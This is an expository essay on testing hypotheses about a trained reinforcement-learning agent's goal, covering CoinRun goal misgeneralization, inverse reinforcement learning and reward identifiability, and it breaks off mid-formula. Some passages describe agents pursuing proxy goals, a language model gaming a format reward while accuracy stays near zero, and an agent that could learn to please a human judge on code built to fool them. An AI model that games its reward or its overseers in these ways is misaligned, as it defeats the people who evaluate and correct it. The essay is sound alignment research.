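# Defining hypotheses about a trained agent's goal: by training reward or by the proxy goal it learned

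## What a hypothesis about a trained agent's goal is

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator. A scoring function rates the results of the agent's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The trained agent often behaves as if it had a goal, such as reaching an object in a maze from any starting point. AI safety researchers want to know what that goal is, because an agent can score perfectly in training and still pursue the wrong thing in a situation that training never included. A hypothesis about the agent's goal can name either the scoring function used to train it or the outcome it learned to pursue.

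### Reward, policy and seed

At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation together with a single number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In the experiments below the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine how probable each action is given each observation. The training algorithm changes the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Over many such changes it moves towards a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return,

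$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When training stops, the weights stay as they are, and the reward function changes nothing further in the agent.

A training run is one pass through this process, from untrained weights to a finished policy. Several steps in a run are random, and a number called the random seed determines their outcomes. In *TANDEM* (2026), a study of training in multi-agent environments, one seed controls the starting weights, the sampling of actions and the order in which the algorithm processes its data, while separate seeds generate the training worlds. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, which may both score well in training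 but behave differently elsewhere. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the seed alone can switch a maze agent's preference from colour to shape.

An agent can learn a proxy goal because training scores only the situations it contains. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but act differently on new data. Which one a training run reaches depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that the network and the algorithm find most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example outside games, in which developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct and supply only correct labels. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label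 a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

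The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged and jumped their way to the end of the level, and they generally ignored the coin. The result held across several training seeds. This behavior is now called goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations outside training. The definition requires competence because an agent that died or got stuck after the coin moved would show a failure of capability, and little about its goal. The reward was correct throughout, since agents received it only for getting the coin. The agents had learned a proxy goal, which correlated with reward in training but differs from the goal the developers meant the reward to specify.

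How strongly an agent learns the proxy goal depends on its training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, increasing the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it were invisible, since the route to the end passes through many of the places where the coin can be. Even agents that had never encountered a displaced coin in training missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible. The coin probably still attracted them weakly, so "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

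The 2% figure is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze tasks in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests, and varied the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents generalised as intended only once that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third.

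Their analysis explains why training with a small share of distinguishing levels can fail to rule out the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does clearly worse by the intended goal. On any other level, every ideal policy for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal, so training there gives no signal against the proxy. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the proxy-pursuing policy is among the acceptable results. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible, because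 whether it happens depends on inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out.

### Testing for a goal

Speaking of a goal at all presupposes some order in what the agent does away from its training levels, and training does not guarantee any. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, checked for it. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, or two such objects in succession, and then put each agent in mazes that held two objects at once. With 24 objects there were 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. If an agent's choices are orderly, a single score per object should suffice to predict them, with the probability of choosing A over B rising with the gap between their scores:

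$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Choices of this form are called Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this pattern, since no agent ever had to choose between two rewarded objects. The agents all had the same architecture and the same kind of maze, so the figure may not hold for other systems, but these agents pursued objects consistently enough for us to form hypotheses about their goals.

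A test for a goal then has three steps:

1. List the candidate hypotheses.
2. Work out how an agent would behave in some test situation under each of them.
3. Put the agent in that situation and compare.

If the predictions are probabilities, the comparison uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis $h$ after observing behaviour $\tau$ is proportional to $P(\tau \mid h)\,P(h)$, where $P(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability of the behaviour if $h$ is true and $P(h)$ is the probability of $h$ before the observation.

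Most of the skill in testing a hypothesis about an agent's goal is in choosing the test situation. The CoinRun agents' behavior when the coin was moved is strong evidence against "reach the coin", but it doesn't show whether they were heading for the end wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or return after passing through, while an agent whose goal is to move right should keep going.

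| Hypothesis | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved | End wall permeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Carries on through the wall |
| What the agents did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Carried on through the wall, 114 times out of 114 |

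All three rows are the same in the first column, so good training behaviour is little help in choosing between them. The last column distinguishes "reach the end wall" from "move right" about as clearly as an experiment can. But it only compares the candidates listed, and the researchers acknowledge that other objectives might fit what they saw.

The training method in this experiment also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just short of the wall, but the policy took the agent straight past it. A hypothesis about "the agent's goal" in this setting is therefore a hypothesis about the policy, and evidence about the critic may suggest a different goal.

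Goal recognition, a field that infers an actor's goal from part of its behaviour, uses the same three steps. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be clumsy or biased, and then scores the observed behaviour against each policy. Older methods usually assumed that the actor pursues its goal optimally. If it does not, their predictions in step two are wrong, and the test can pick the wrong goal even when the right one is on the list.

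### Three claims in one sentence

If someone reports, after such a test, that an agent's goal is R, they could mean that R is the reward it was trained on or that R is the goal it learned. The field's usual language makes this ambiguity easy to miss. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise gives the agent the goal of choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. This is a fine description of the problem that the training algorithm is working on, but applied to the finished network it is a prediction, and CoinRun shows that it can be false.

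The hypothesis that an agent's goal is R may mean, first, that **the agent was trained on R**. Anyone with the training code can check this claim about the agent's history without observing its behavior. If R is the reward for coins, the claim is true of every CoinRun agent.

It may mean that **the agent pursues the outcomes that R scores highly**. In CoinRun that would be collecting coins, so the claim is mostly false of the agents that ran past them. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes these two claims by separating an agent's success metric, which is the output of the reward function, from its target states, which are the states its learned policy leads it to pursue. The claim about what the agent pursues is a claim about behaviour, and it can be true even if nothing inside the network represents a goal. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs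 the corresponding task well, and they accept that the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals.

The hypothesis may instead be that **the agent pursues the reward signal itself**. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls such an agent a reward optimizer, and his criterion is that it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This choice never arises in CoinRun, because the coin and the reward always arrive together. A coin-seeker and a reward-seeker would both go to the displaced coin, so an agent that runs past it is evidence against both descriptions. Whether some language models meet Turner's criterion is still disputed.

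In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its past reward. R had trained this agent, but the agent was not pursuing what R scores highly, and it is hard to describe it as pursuing the reward signal. Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguishes "optimised" from "optimising", and Turner uses these terms to argue that an agent optimised by reward in training need not be optimising for reward.

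### What the hypotheses range over

A proxy goal can be written as a reward function, so the form of a hypothesis does not show whether it is about the training reward or a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define proxy goals this way. In one of their mazes, the intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time. Langosco and colleagues write R for the reward the designers intended and R′ for the one the agent appears to optimise. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For CoinRun, this set contains functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

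Let R′ be a reward for reaching the end of the level. As a reward-level hypothesis, R′ means that the agent behaves like agents trained on R′. As a goal-level hypothesis, it means that the agent pursues the end of the level, whatever its training reward. The goal-level hypothesis fits the CoinRun agents fairly well, even though they weren't trained on R′. Agents that were trained on R′ might learn to pursue something else, such as moving right.

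The two readings can also differ in whether a test can tell hypotheses apart. Suppose R′ gives a reward of 10 at the spot beside the wall where the training coin lies. R and R′ then give the same reward at the same moment on every training level, so training on either one, with the same seed and levels, produces the same network. No later test could tell the two reward-level hypotheses apart, because they predict the same agents. The goal-level hypotheses "reach the coin" and "reach the end" can still be tested against each other, because they predict different behavior once someone moves the coin.

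The choice enters at step two, where the tester turns a hypothesis into predicted behaviour. Langosco and colleagues mention two alternative ways to fill in the term for this prediction, $p(\tau \mid R)$. One is a formula that makes a course of action exponentially more probable the more reward it collects, which describes an agent that pursues R, though imperfectly. The other is to train agents on R and record what they do. The two should roughly agree where training on R reliably produces pursuit of R. They disagree in CoinRun when R rewards getting the coin and the coin has been moved, because the formula favours going to the coin while the trained agents run to the end of the level.

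A tester can define hypotheses about a trained agent's goal in three ways. The first is to make each hypothesis a training reward, use it to predict how agents trained on it behave, and treat differences among those agents as noise. The second is to make each hypothesis a learned goal, on the grounds that what the agent came to pursue is what needs explaining. The third is to include both in one model, where each training reward gives probabilities to several learned goals and each goal gives probabilities to behaviour.

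## The case for defining hypotheses by reward

A person can write down a reward function as a few lines of code or a table of numbers, so a tester can list candidate rewards. The tester can then derive predictions from each candidate without relying on hunches about the agent, either by computing a near-optimal policy for the reward or by training agents on it and watching them. Whoever trained an agent also knows which reward they used, so a tester can practise on agents with known rewards and count how often a method picks the right one. Nobody has a similar record of what a network learned to pursue.

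### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed actions. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the actions come in.

Most of this research concerns human experts, such as drivers, and aims to build a robot that can do the expert's job, but the method also applies to other actors. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) mention a psychologist who can rebuild a maze to find out what motivates a mouse. A trained agent is a better subject than the mouse because a tester can run it a thousand times in any level the simulator can produce.

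Inferring an agent's reward, rather than only recording its policy, helps an observer predict its behaviour in new circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) supports this with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a rule fitted to past behaviour is a poor guide to behaviour under a new economic policy, but an observer who knows what people want can work out their new decisions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from finance, in which an economist predicting the effect of a tax on trading needs to know investors' preferences, not just their past trades. The same problem arises in out-of-distribution tests. A record of what an agent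 did in its training levels gives no prediction for a level with the coin somewhere else, but a reward gives one for any level in which someone can compute the best actions.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

To compare a reward with behaviour, the tester needs the probability of each action under that reward. Assuming that the agent always takes the best action is a bad idea, because a single mistake would then give the true reward a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

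The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which has the same exponential form as the choices between maze objects in Brown and Young's study. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that an agent can expect under $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays perfectly from then on. The probability of the action is then

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

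The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always picking the best one. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 2$ and 98% at $\beta = 4$. For any fixed $\beta$ above 0, it makes mistakes most often when the actions are close in value and a mistake loses little.

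Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the formula as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so behaviour alone cannot determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. Most authors treat $\beta$ as known. For a trained network that assumption needs justification, and a tester would have to estimate $\beta$ from agents with known rewards.

The tester multiplies the probabilities of the actions in a run $\tau$ in an environment $\xi$ to get $P(\tau \mid h)$, the probability of the whole run used in Bayes' rule. The tester can leave out the environment's chance events because they have the same probability under every candidate reward, so they cancel when the tester compares candidates.

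### Choosing the most informative test

With predictions in hand, the tester can also calculate which test to run. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this out for an observer who may choose the situation in which an expert acts. They rank situations by expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the reward that a test should bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the observer is sure of one reward and one bit when two rewards are equally probable. If $D$ stands for the observations so far, the gain from testing in environment $\xi$ is

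$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, \xi}\Big[\log p(\tau \mid r, \xi) - \log p(\tau \mid \xi, D)\Big].$$

The first logarithm is of a run's probability under one reward, and the second is of the run's average probability over all the rewards still under consideration. A test is informative if the runs that a reward produces are much more probable under that reward than on average over those rewards.

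The averages rarely have an exact solution, so the observer estimates them by simulation. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw $N_r$ rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{N_r}$ from current beliefs, so that more probable rewards come up more often.
2. For each candidate environment $\xi$ and each sampled reward $r_i$, compute the Boltzmann-rational policy and simulate $N_\tau$ runs $\tau_{ij}$ with it.
3. Calculate the probability of every simulated run under the reward that produced it, and its average probability under all the sampled rewards. The estimated gain is

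$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N_r N_\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} \sum_{j=1}^{N_\tau} \Big[\log p(\tau_{ij} \mid r_i, \xi) - \log \tfrac{1}{N_r} \sum_{k=1}^{N_r} p(\tau_{ij} \mid r_k, \xi)\Big].$$

4. Put the real agent in the environment with the highest estimate and record what it does.
5. Update the probabilities of the rewards by Bayes' rule, and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

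Statisticians call the estimate in step 3 nested Monte Carlo, because it has one average over random samples inside another.

Suppose the tester thinks a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level are equally probable, and predicts behaviour from the Boltzmann formula. With the coin at the end, both rewards predict the same run, so the information gain is zero. If the coin is moved and each reward gives a probability of 0.9 to its own route and 0.1 to the other, the gain is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, and seeing the agent take one of the routes raises the probability of the matching reward from 50% to 90%. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the gain is 0.92 bits and the probability of the matching reward rises to 99%.

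Skipping this calculation and testing wherever the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict can reveal nothing about the reward. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule of this kind in 2023. Bajgar and colleagues tried it in a grid of 36 squares, in which the observer had to infer the penalties for mud, water and lava from an expert's routes. One corner was a jail that no one could leave. Every action in jail has the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them at random, which makes its next action as unpredictable as possible. An observer following the rule sent the expert to jail in every test and learned nothing. Choosing tests by expected information gain avoids this problem because all candidate rewards predict the same random actions in jail, so the gain from testing there is zero.

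In a follow-up, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues ran the jail world 16 times with different random rewards. In every run, tests chosen by expected information gain gave the observer enough information to compute an optimal policy within ten steps.

The follow-up also distinguishes observers who want to learn the reward itself, as when biologists study what drives a mouse, from those who only want a policy that earns high reward. Finding a good policy takes fewer tests, because an observer who knows the agent should go round lava doesn't need to know exactly how bad lava is. Someone testing a trained agent usually wants to learn the reward, and in that case maximises information about it directly.

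For the second aim, Bajgar and colleagues prove that the tests will end. As long as no policy is probably good enough, there is a state in which watching the expert yields at least a certain minimum of information. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the observer can run only a finite number of these tests. This was the first such proof for active methods that allow an expert to make mistakes. However, the bound is useless for planning. For 36 states and five actions, with $\beta = 2$, a discount of 0.9, a tolerated loss of 1 and a tolerated failure probability of 10%, it is about 55 billion demonstrations.

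Simulation is the practical bottleneck, because the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of states. Bajgar and colleagues reduce this computation by running more simulations of the environments that might still turn out best, judged by the current estimate plus three times its uncertainty. Spreading the runs evenly took about twice as much simulation to reach the same result.

### Candidate rewards and candidate environments

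Two related lines of work extend the procedure. One changes the question the subject is asked, and the other changes what the tester may build.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the person who writes the reward. In the paper, a designer called Alice tunes the reward of a flight-booking program until the program picks the right flight in her example. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never happened to choose a bad one. Her final reward shows which flight she thinks is best, but not how she ranks the others. The paper proposes showing her a small set of candidate rewards, which need not lead to the best flight, and asking which she prefers. If she chooses a reward that leads to an \$8 daytime flight over one that leads to a \$6 overnight flight, the program learns about a preference that her original reward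 left out.

Testers learn more about an agent's preferences when its favourite option is missing. If the agent always reaches the coin, they learn only that it ranks the coin first. Testing it on levels without a coin could show what it ranks second.

Mindermann and colleagues also make use of having rewards as a list. They simulate in advance the behaviour that each reward in a pool of 100 leads to and store the runs, so choosing a question needs no further planning. A pool that small is enough because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. With it they could still infer the true reward from among a million candidates, and questions chosen for their information gain left much less uncertainty than random ones. However, all the answers came from simulated designers who followed the same Boltzmann formula that the method assumes.

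Others let the tester design the whole environment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use information gain to propose driving scenes in which the current reward for an autonomous car may go wrong. The scenes were harder than those from other selection rules, and the reward improved faster. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis choose environments by possible loss instead. With $V^*_{R,T}$ for the best achievable return under reward $R$ in environment $T$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ for the return of policy $\pi$, they pick the environment that solves

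$$\max_{T} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

The criterion selects the environment in which even the best compromise between the candidate rewards would score poorly on some of them. Unlike information gain, it places no value on removing uncertainty that could never affect behaviour.

Their maze example shows why the environment matters. An expert heads for the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. In a fixed maze the nearest goal is always the same one, so an observer could watch forever without discovering the other two. When the method redesigned the maze after each run, three mazes were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava. The runs are independent given the reward and the mazes, so the observer can combine the evidence simply by multiplying the runs' probabilities.

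### What happens to differences between agents

None of these formulas includes the random seed. $Q^*_R$ depends only on the reward and the environment, so the Boltzmann formula gives one policy for each reward. He and Dragan go further and assign a single optimal run to each pair of reward and environment. If two networks trained on $R$ behave differently, then under the formula at least one of them must be making mistakes, and a tester who sees many such differences will settle on a lower $\beta$.

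This works for erratic differences but not for consistent ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has three routes to the office. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day. It treats each departure from the best route as a separate accident, because it assumes that earlier actions have no bearing on the next one, given the reward and the current state.

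A tester who makes this mistake can reject the true reward. Suppose that one in ten agents trained on $R$ always turns left at a certain junction and the others always turn right. The probability that an agent trained on $R$ turns left on all of its first ten visits is then 0.1. If the tester instead treats each left turn as an independent slip with probability 0.1, they will calculate a probability of one in ten billion.

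The reward-level position has a good answer to this, which is to put the noise at the level of the agent. Laidlaw and Dragan give each whole policy a probability that rises with its expected return $J_R(\pi)$:

$$p(\pi \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J_R(\pi)\big).$$

This model allows an agent to have habits. The four trips on route A make policies that favour route A more probable, so the model predicts route A with higher probability on day five. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the model predicted real people's actions far better than the standard Boltzmann model did, and about as well as a model trained on a large amount of human play. Each hypothesis is still a reward, but it is now paired with a range of policies.

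With trained agents the tester can estimate that range directly, by training $K$ networks on $R$ with different seeds and averaging their predictions:

$$p(\tau \mid R, \xi) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tau \mid \pi_k, \xi).$$

This multiplies the training bill, but it needs no assumption that training produces near-optimal agents, and it captures whatever quirks the training process has.

Even so, differences between agents trained on the same reward count as noise, and this affects which tests the tester runs. Mindermann and colleagues write expected information gain as the entropy of the response (how unpredictable it is overall) minus the entropy it would still have if the reward were known. Differences between same-reward agents add to both terms. If half of the agents trained on $R_1$ turn left at a fork, and so do half of those trained on $R_2$, the fork has an expected information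 gain of zero, so the tester will skip it. This is the right choice for a question about the reward, though the split might interest someone who wants to know why those agents differ.

### Evidence that behaviour follows the reward

Treating the spread as noise is reasonable only if the spread is small compared with the differences that rewards make. Wu, Wang and Yao measured both in an October 2026 experiment, reported in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to identify a hidden target. The agent can consult several tools, each of which carries a penalty and returns a noisy clue, and it can stop and answer at any time. The task is small enough for a computer to find the optimal policy exactly.

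The networks had the same design but were trained on different rewards. One reward gave credit only for a correct final answer, minus a penalty for the tools used. Another scored each clue by how much it immediately raised confidence in an answer, minus the tool penalty, and gave no credit for what the clue made possible later. A third added intermediate rewards to the reward for correct answers, designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

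The researchers then compared each network with a list of candidate decision rules. The full look-ahead rule plans through all the remaining clues. The one-step rule estimates how good an answer would be after one more clue. A third rule picks whichever tool reduces uncertainty most for its cost, and a fourth fixes its sequence of tools in advance. They also added a rule that looks two clues ahead. They measured difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two rules give every action the same probability and 1 when they never choose the same action. Before looking at the networks, Wu and colleagues had selected 4,096 situations because the candidate rules differed there, and they averaged the distance over these situations.

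| Training reward | Full look-ahead | Two-step look-ahead | One-step look-ahead | Uncertainty reduction | Fixed sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| Immediate progress | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Correct answer plus intermediate payments | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |

Changing the reward changed which rule the network most resembled. In 1,024 situations where full and one-step look-ahead lead to different actions, networks trained for correct answers matched full look-ahead 88.7% of the time, and networks trained for immediate progress did so 11.4% of the time. The standard deviation across five seeds was about two percentage points in each group. Two networks that each match full look-ahead in 88.7% of situations must match each other in at least 77% of them, so networks from different seeds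 with similar averages cannot disagree widely.

Two further results make chance an unlikely explanation for the contrast. When the researchers gradually increased the weight that the progress reward gave to later gains, the networks' choices moved from the one-step rule to full look-ahead. The change came at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range in which the optimal actions for the reward itself changed. The researchers also told some networks that four clues remained instead of two, while keeping all the evidence the same. The extra clues matter only to an agent that plans ahead. Networks trained for correct answers shifted their action probabilities by 0.187, close to the optimal policy's shift of 0.204, while those trained for immediate progress shifted theirs by 0.021, compared with an exact prediction of 0.

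The contrast also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which the team trained on written descriptions of the same task. The contrast remained when the descriptions were reworded.

This evidence supports reward-level hypotheses where the rewards conflict during training. In 97% of a sample of 256 tasks, full and one-step look-ahead already differed noticeably in their first decision. Training on one reward therefore gave constant evidence against the behaviour the other would have favoured. In CoinRun, a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level never conflicted in training. The study has no comparable case, and its low spread between seeds may not hold in one. The comparison can also only find the best match among the listed candidates, and Wu and colleagues note that a close match does not reveal the algorithm inside the network.

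### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The classic objection to inferring rewards is that the answer is never unique. If the reward is the same constant everywhere, every action is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does. A less trivial case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

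$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In a maze, this might pay a mouse for each step towards the cheese and charge it for each step away. Over a whole run the additions cancel, because every $\Phi(s_t)$ enters once with a plus and once with a minus, apart from the one at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change its starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

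Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves for agents that choose probabilistically, in a way close to the Boltzmann formula. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The agent's policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ of the reward's numbers remain free. In a world of 36 squares and five actions, knowing the policy perfectly would fix 144 of the reward's 180 numbers and leave 36 open.

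The constant reward is the easier half of the objection to answer. It fits every behaviour only if the tester assumes perfect play and checks only whether each action was optimal. Under the Boltzmann formula, a constant reward makes all actions equally probable, so it predicts aimless behaviour. If an agent completes a level in 50 purposeful steps, with five actions to choose from at each, its sequence of actions has a probability of $5^{-50}$ under that hypothesis. Agents trained on a constant reward would also be unlikely to behave this way, since nothing would push them towards competence.

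The reply to the objection about shaped and rescaled rewards is to count all behaviourally equivalent rewards as one hypothesis. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. In their setting, where reward depends only on the state, adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number gives an equivalent reward. For example, if four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent reward (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). One can rescale every reward in this way, so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and use the result to represent the whole class.

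Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any kind of data and any use of the inferred reward, ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result in that use. For example, observing a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that preserve the average reward of each action. None of these changes affects the optimal policy in that environment, so a tester who wants to predict behaviour there doesn't need to tell these rewards apart.

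The experiment by Wu and colleagues bears on whether such classes still hold in real training, which never reaches the exact optimum. Their intermediate rewards were a form of potential-based shaping with a small disturbance. Networks trained with these rewards matched full look-ahead in 87.9% of the decisive situations, compared with 88.7% for networks trained without them. This result supports the reply, though it comes from only one task.

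Rewards that agree in one environment may disagree in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward inferred in one environment can be wrong by any amount in any other environment that responds differently to the agent's actions. Testers can help address this by building new environments. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that comes from how a reward is written, which no experiment can remove, from ambiguity that comes from having run too few experiments. If the tester may choose any rules for how actions change the state, a small, logarithmic number of environments removes the second kind.

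Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. A tester cannot adjust the discount factor of a finished network, so using different environments is the practical option. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for "sufficiently different" that a computer can check. Each environment leaves one unknown number per state, so two environments with $n$ states each leave $2n$ unknowns. Because the reward is the same in both, the two policies give a system of linear equations for these unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of that system has rank $2n - 1$.

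Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of the agent's actions, as the weather does, no number of experts or environments is enough to identify the reward. A bonus for sunny days, for example, would never change the agent's decisions, so the tester can ignore it when predicting behaviour, as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control.

These theorems all assume that the agent is optimal, or nearly so, for the same reward in every environment where the tester puts it. For trained networks, this assumption matters more than any ambiguity in the reward. A CoinRun agent violates it when the coin is moved. The agent runs to the end of the level, so a tester using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that it was trained with a reward for reaching the end, when the reward was for getting the coin. Testing it in more environments would only make the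 tester more confident in the wrong training reward. The argument that reward is not the optimization target applies to the method because of this assumption.

A defender of reward-level hypotheses can instead base predictions on trained agents rather than on the reward formula, which correctly predicts behavior when the coin is displaced. But this makes the hypotheses coarser, because rewards that agree on every training level, such as one for the coin and one for the place beside the wall, now count as a single class. The tester can predict what such agents will do in a new level by running them there, but cannot tell from the class alone which of its rewards, if any, describes what they pursue.

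## The case for defining hypotheses by learned goals

Two testers can agree that the CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching coins and still disagree about what the agents will do when the coin moves. They disagree about what the agents learned to pursue, and a goal-level hypothesis is directly about that. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the main argument for this approach in 2022, when he argued that training an agent on a reward does not by itself make that reward the agent's goal.

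*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that textbooks often describe the training reward as if it determined the agent's goal. Practitioners often do the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a model that cannot yet solve its maths problems but earns part of its reward for putting an answer in a box. The format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The guide concludes that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant." This is right about which behaviour training will strengthen, but the finished model might be pursuing boxed answers, answers that look convincing, or the score itself, and the training curves are consistent with all three.

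### How reward changes a network

Turner's first premise, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concerns what reward does to a network. REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient algorithms, shows it most clearly. After an episode it changes the weights $w$ by

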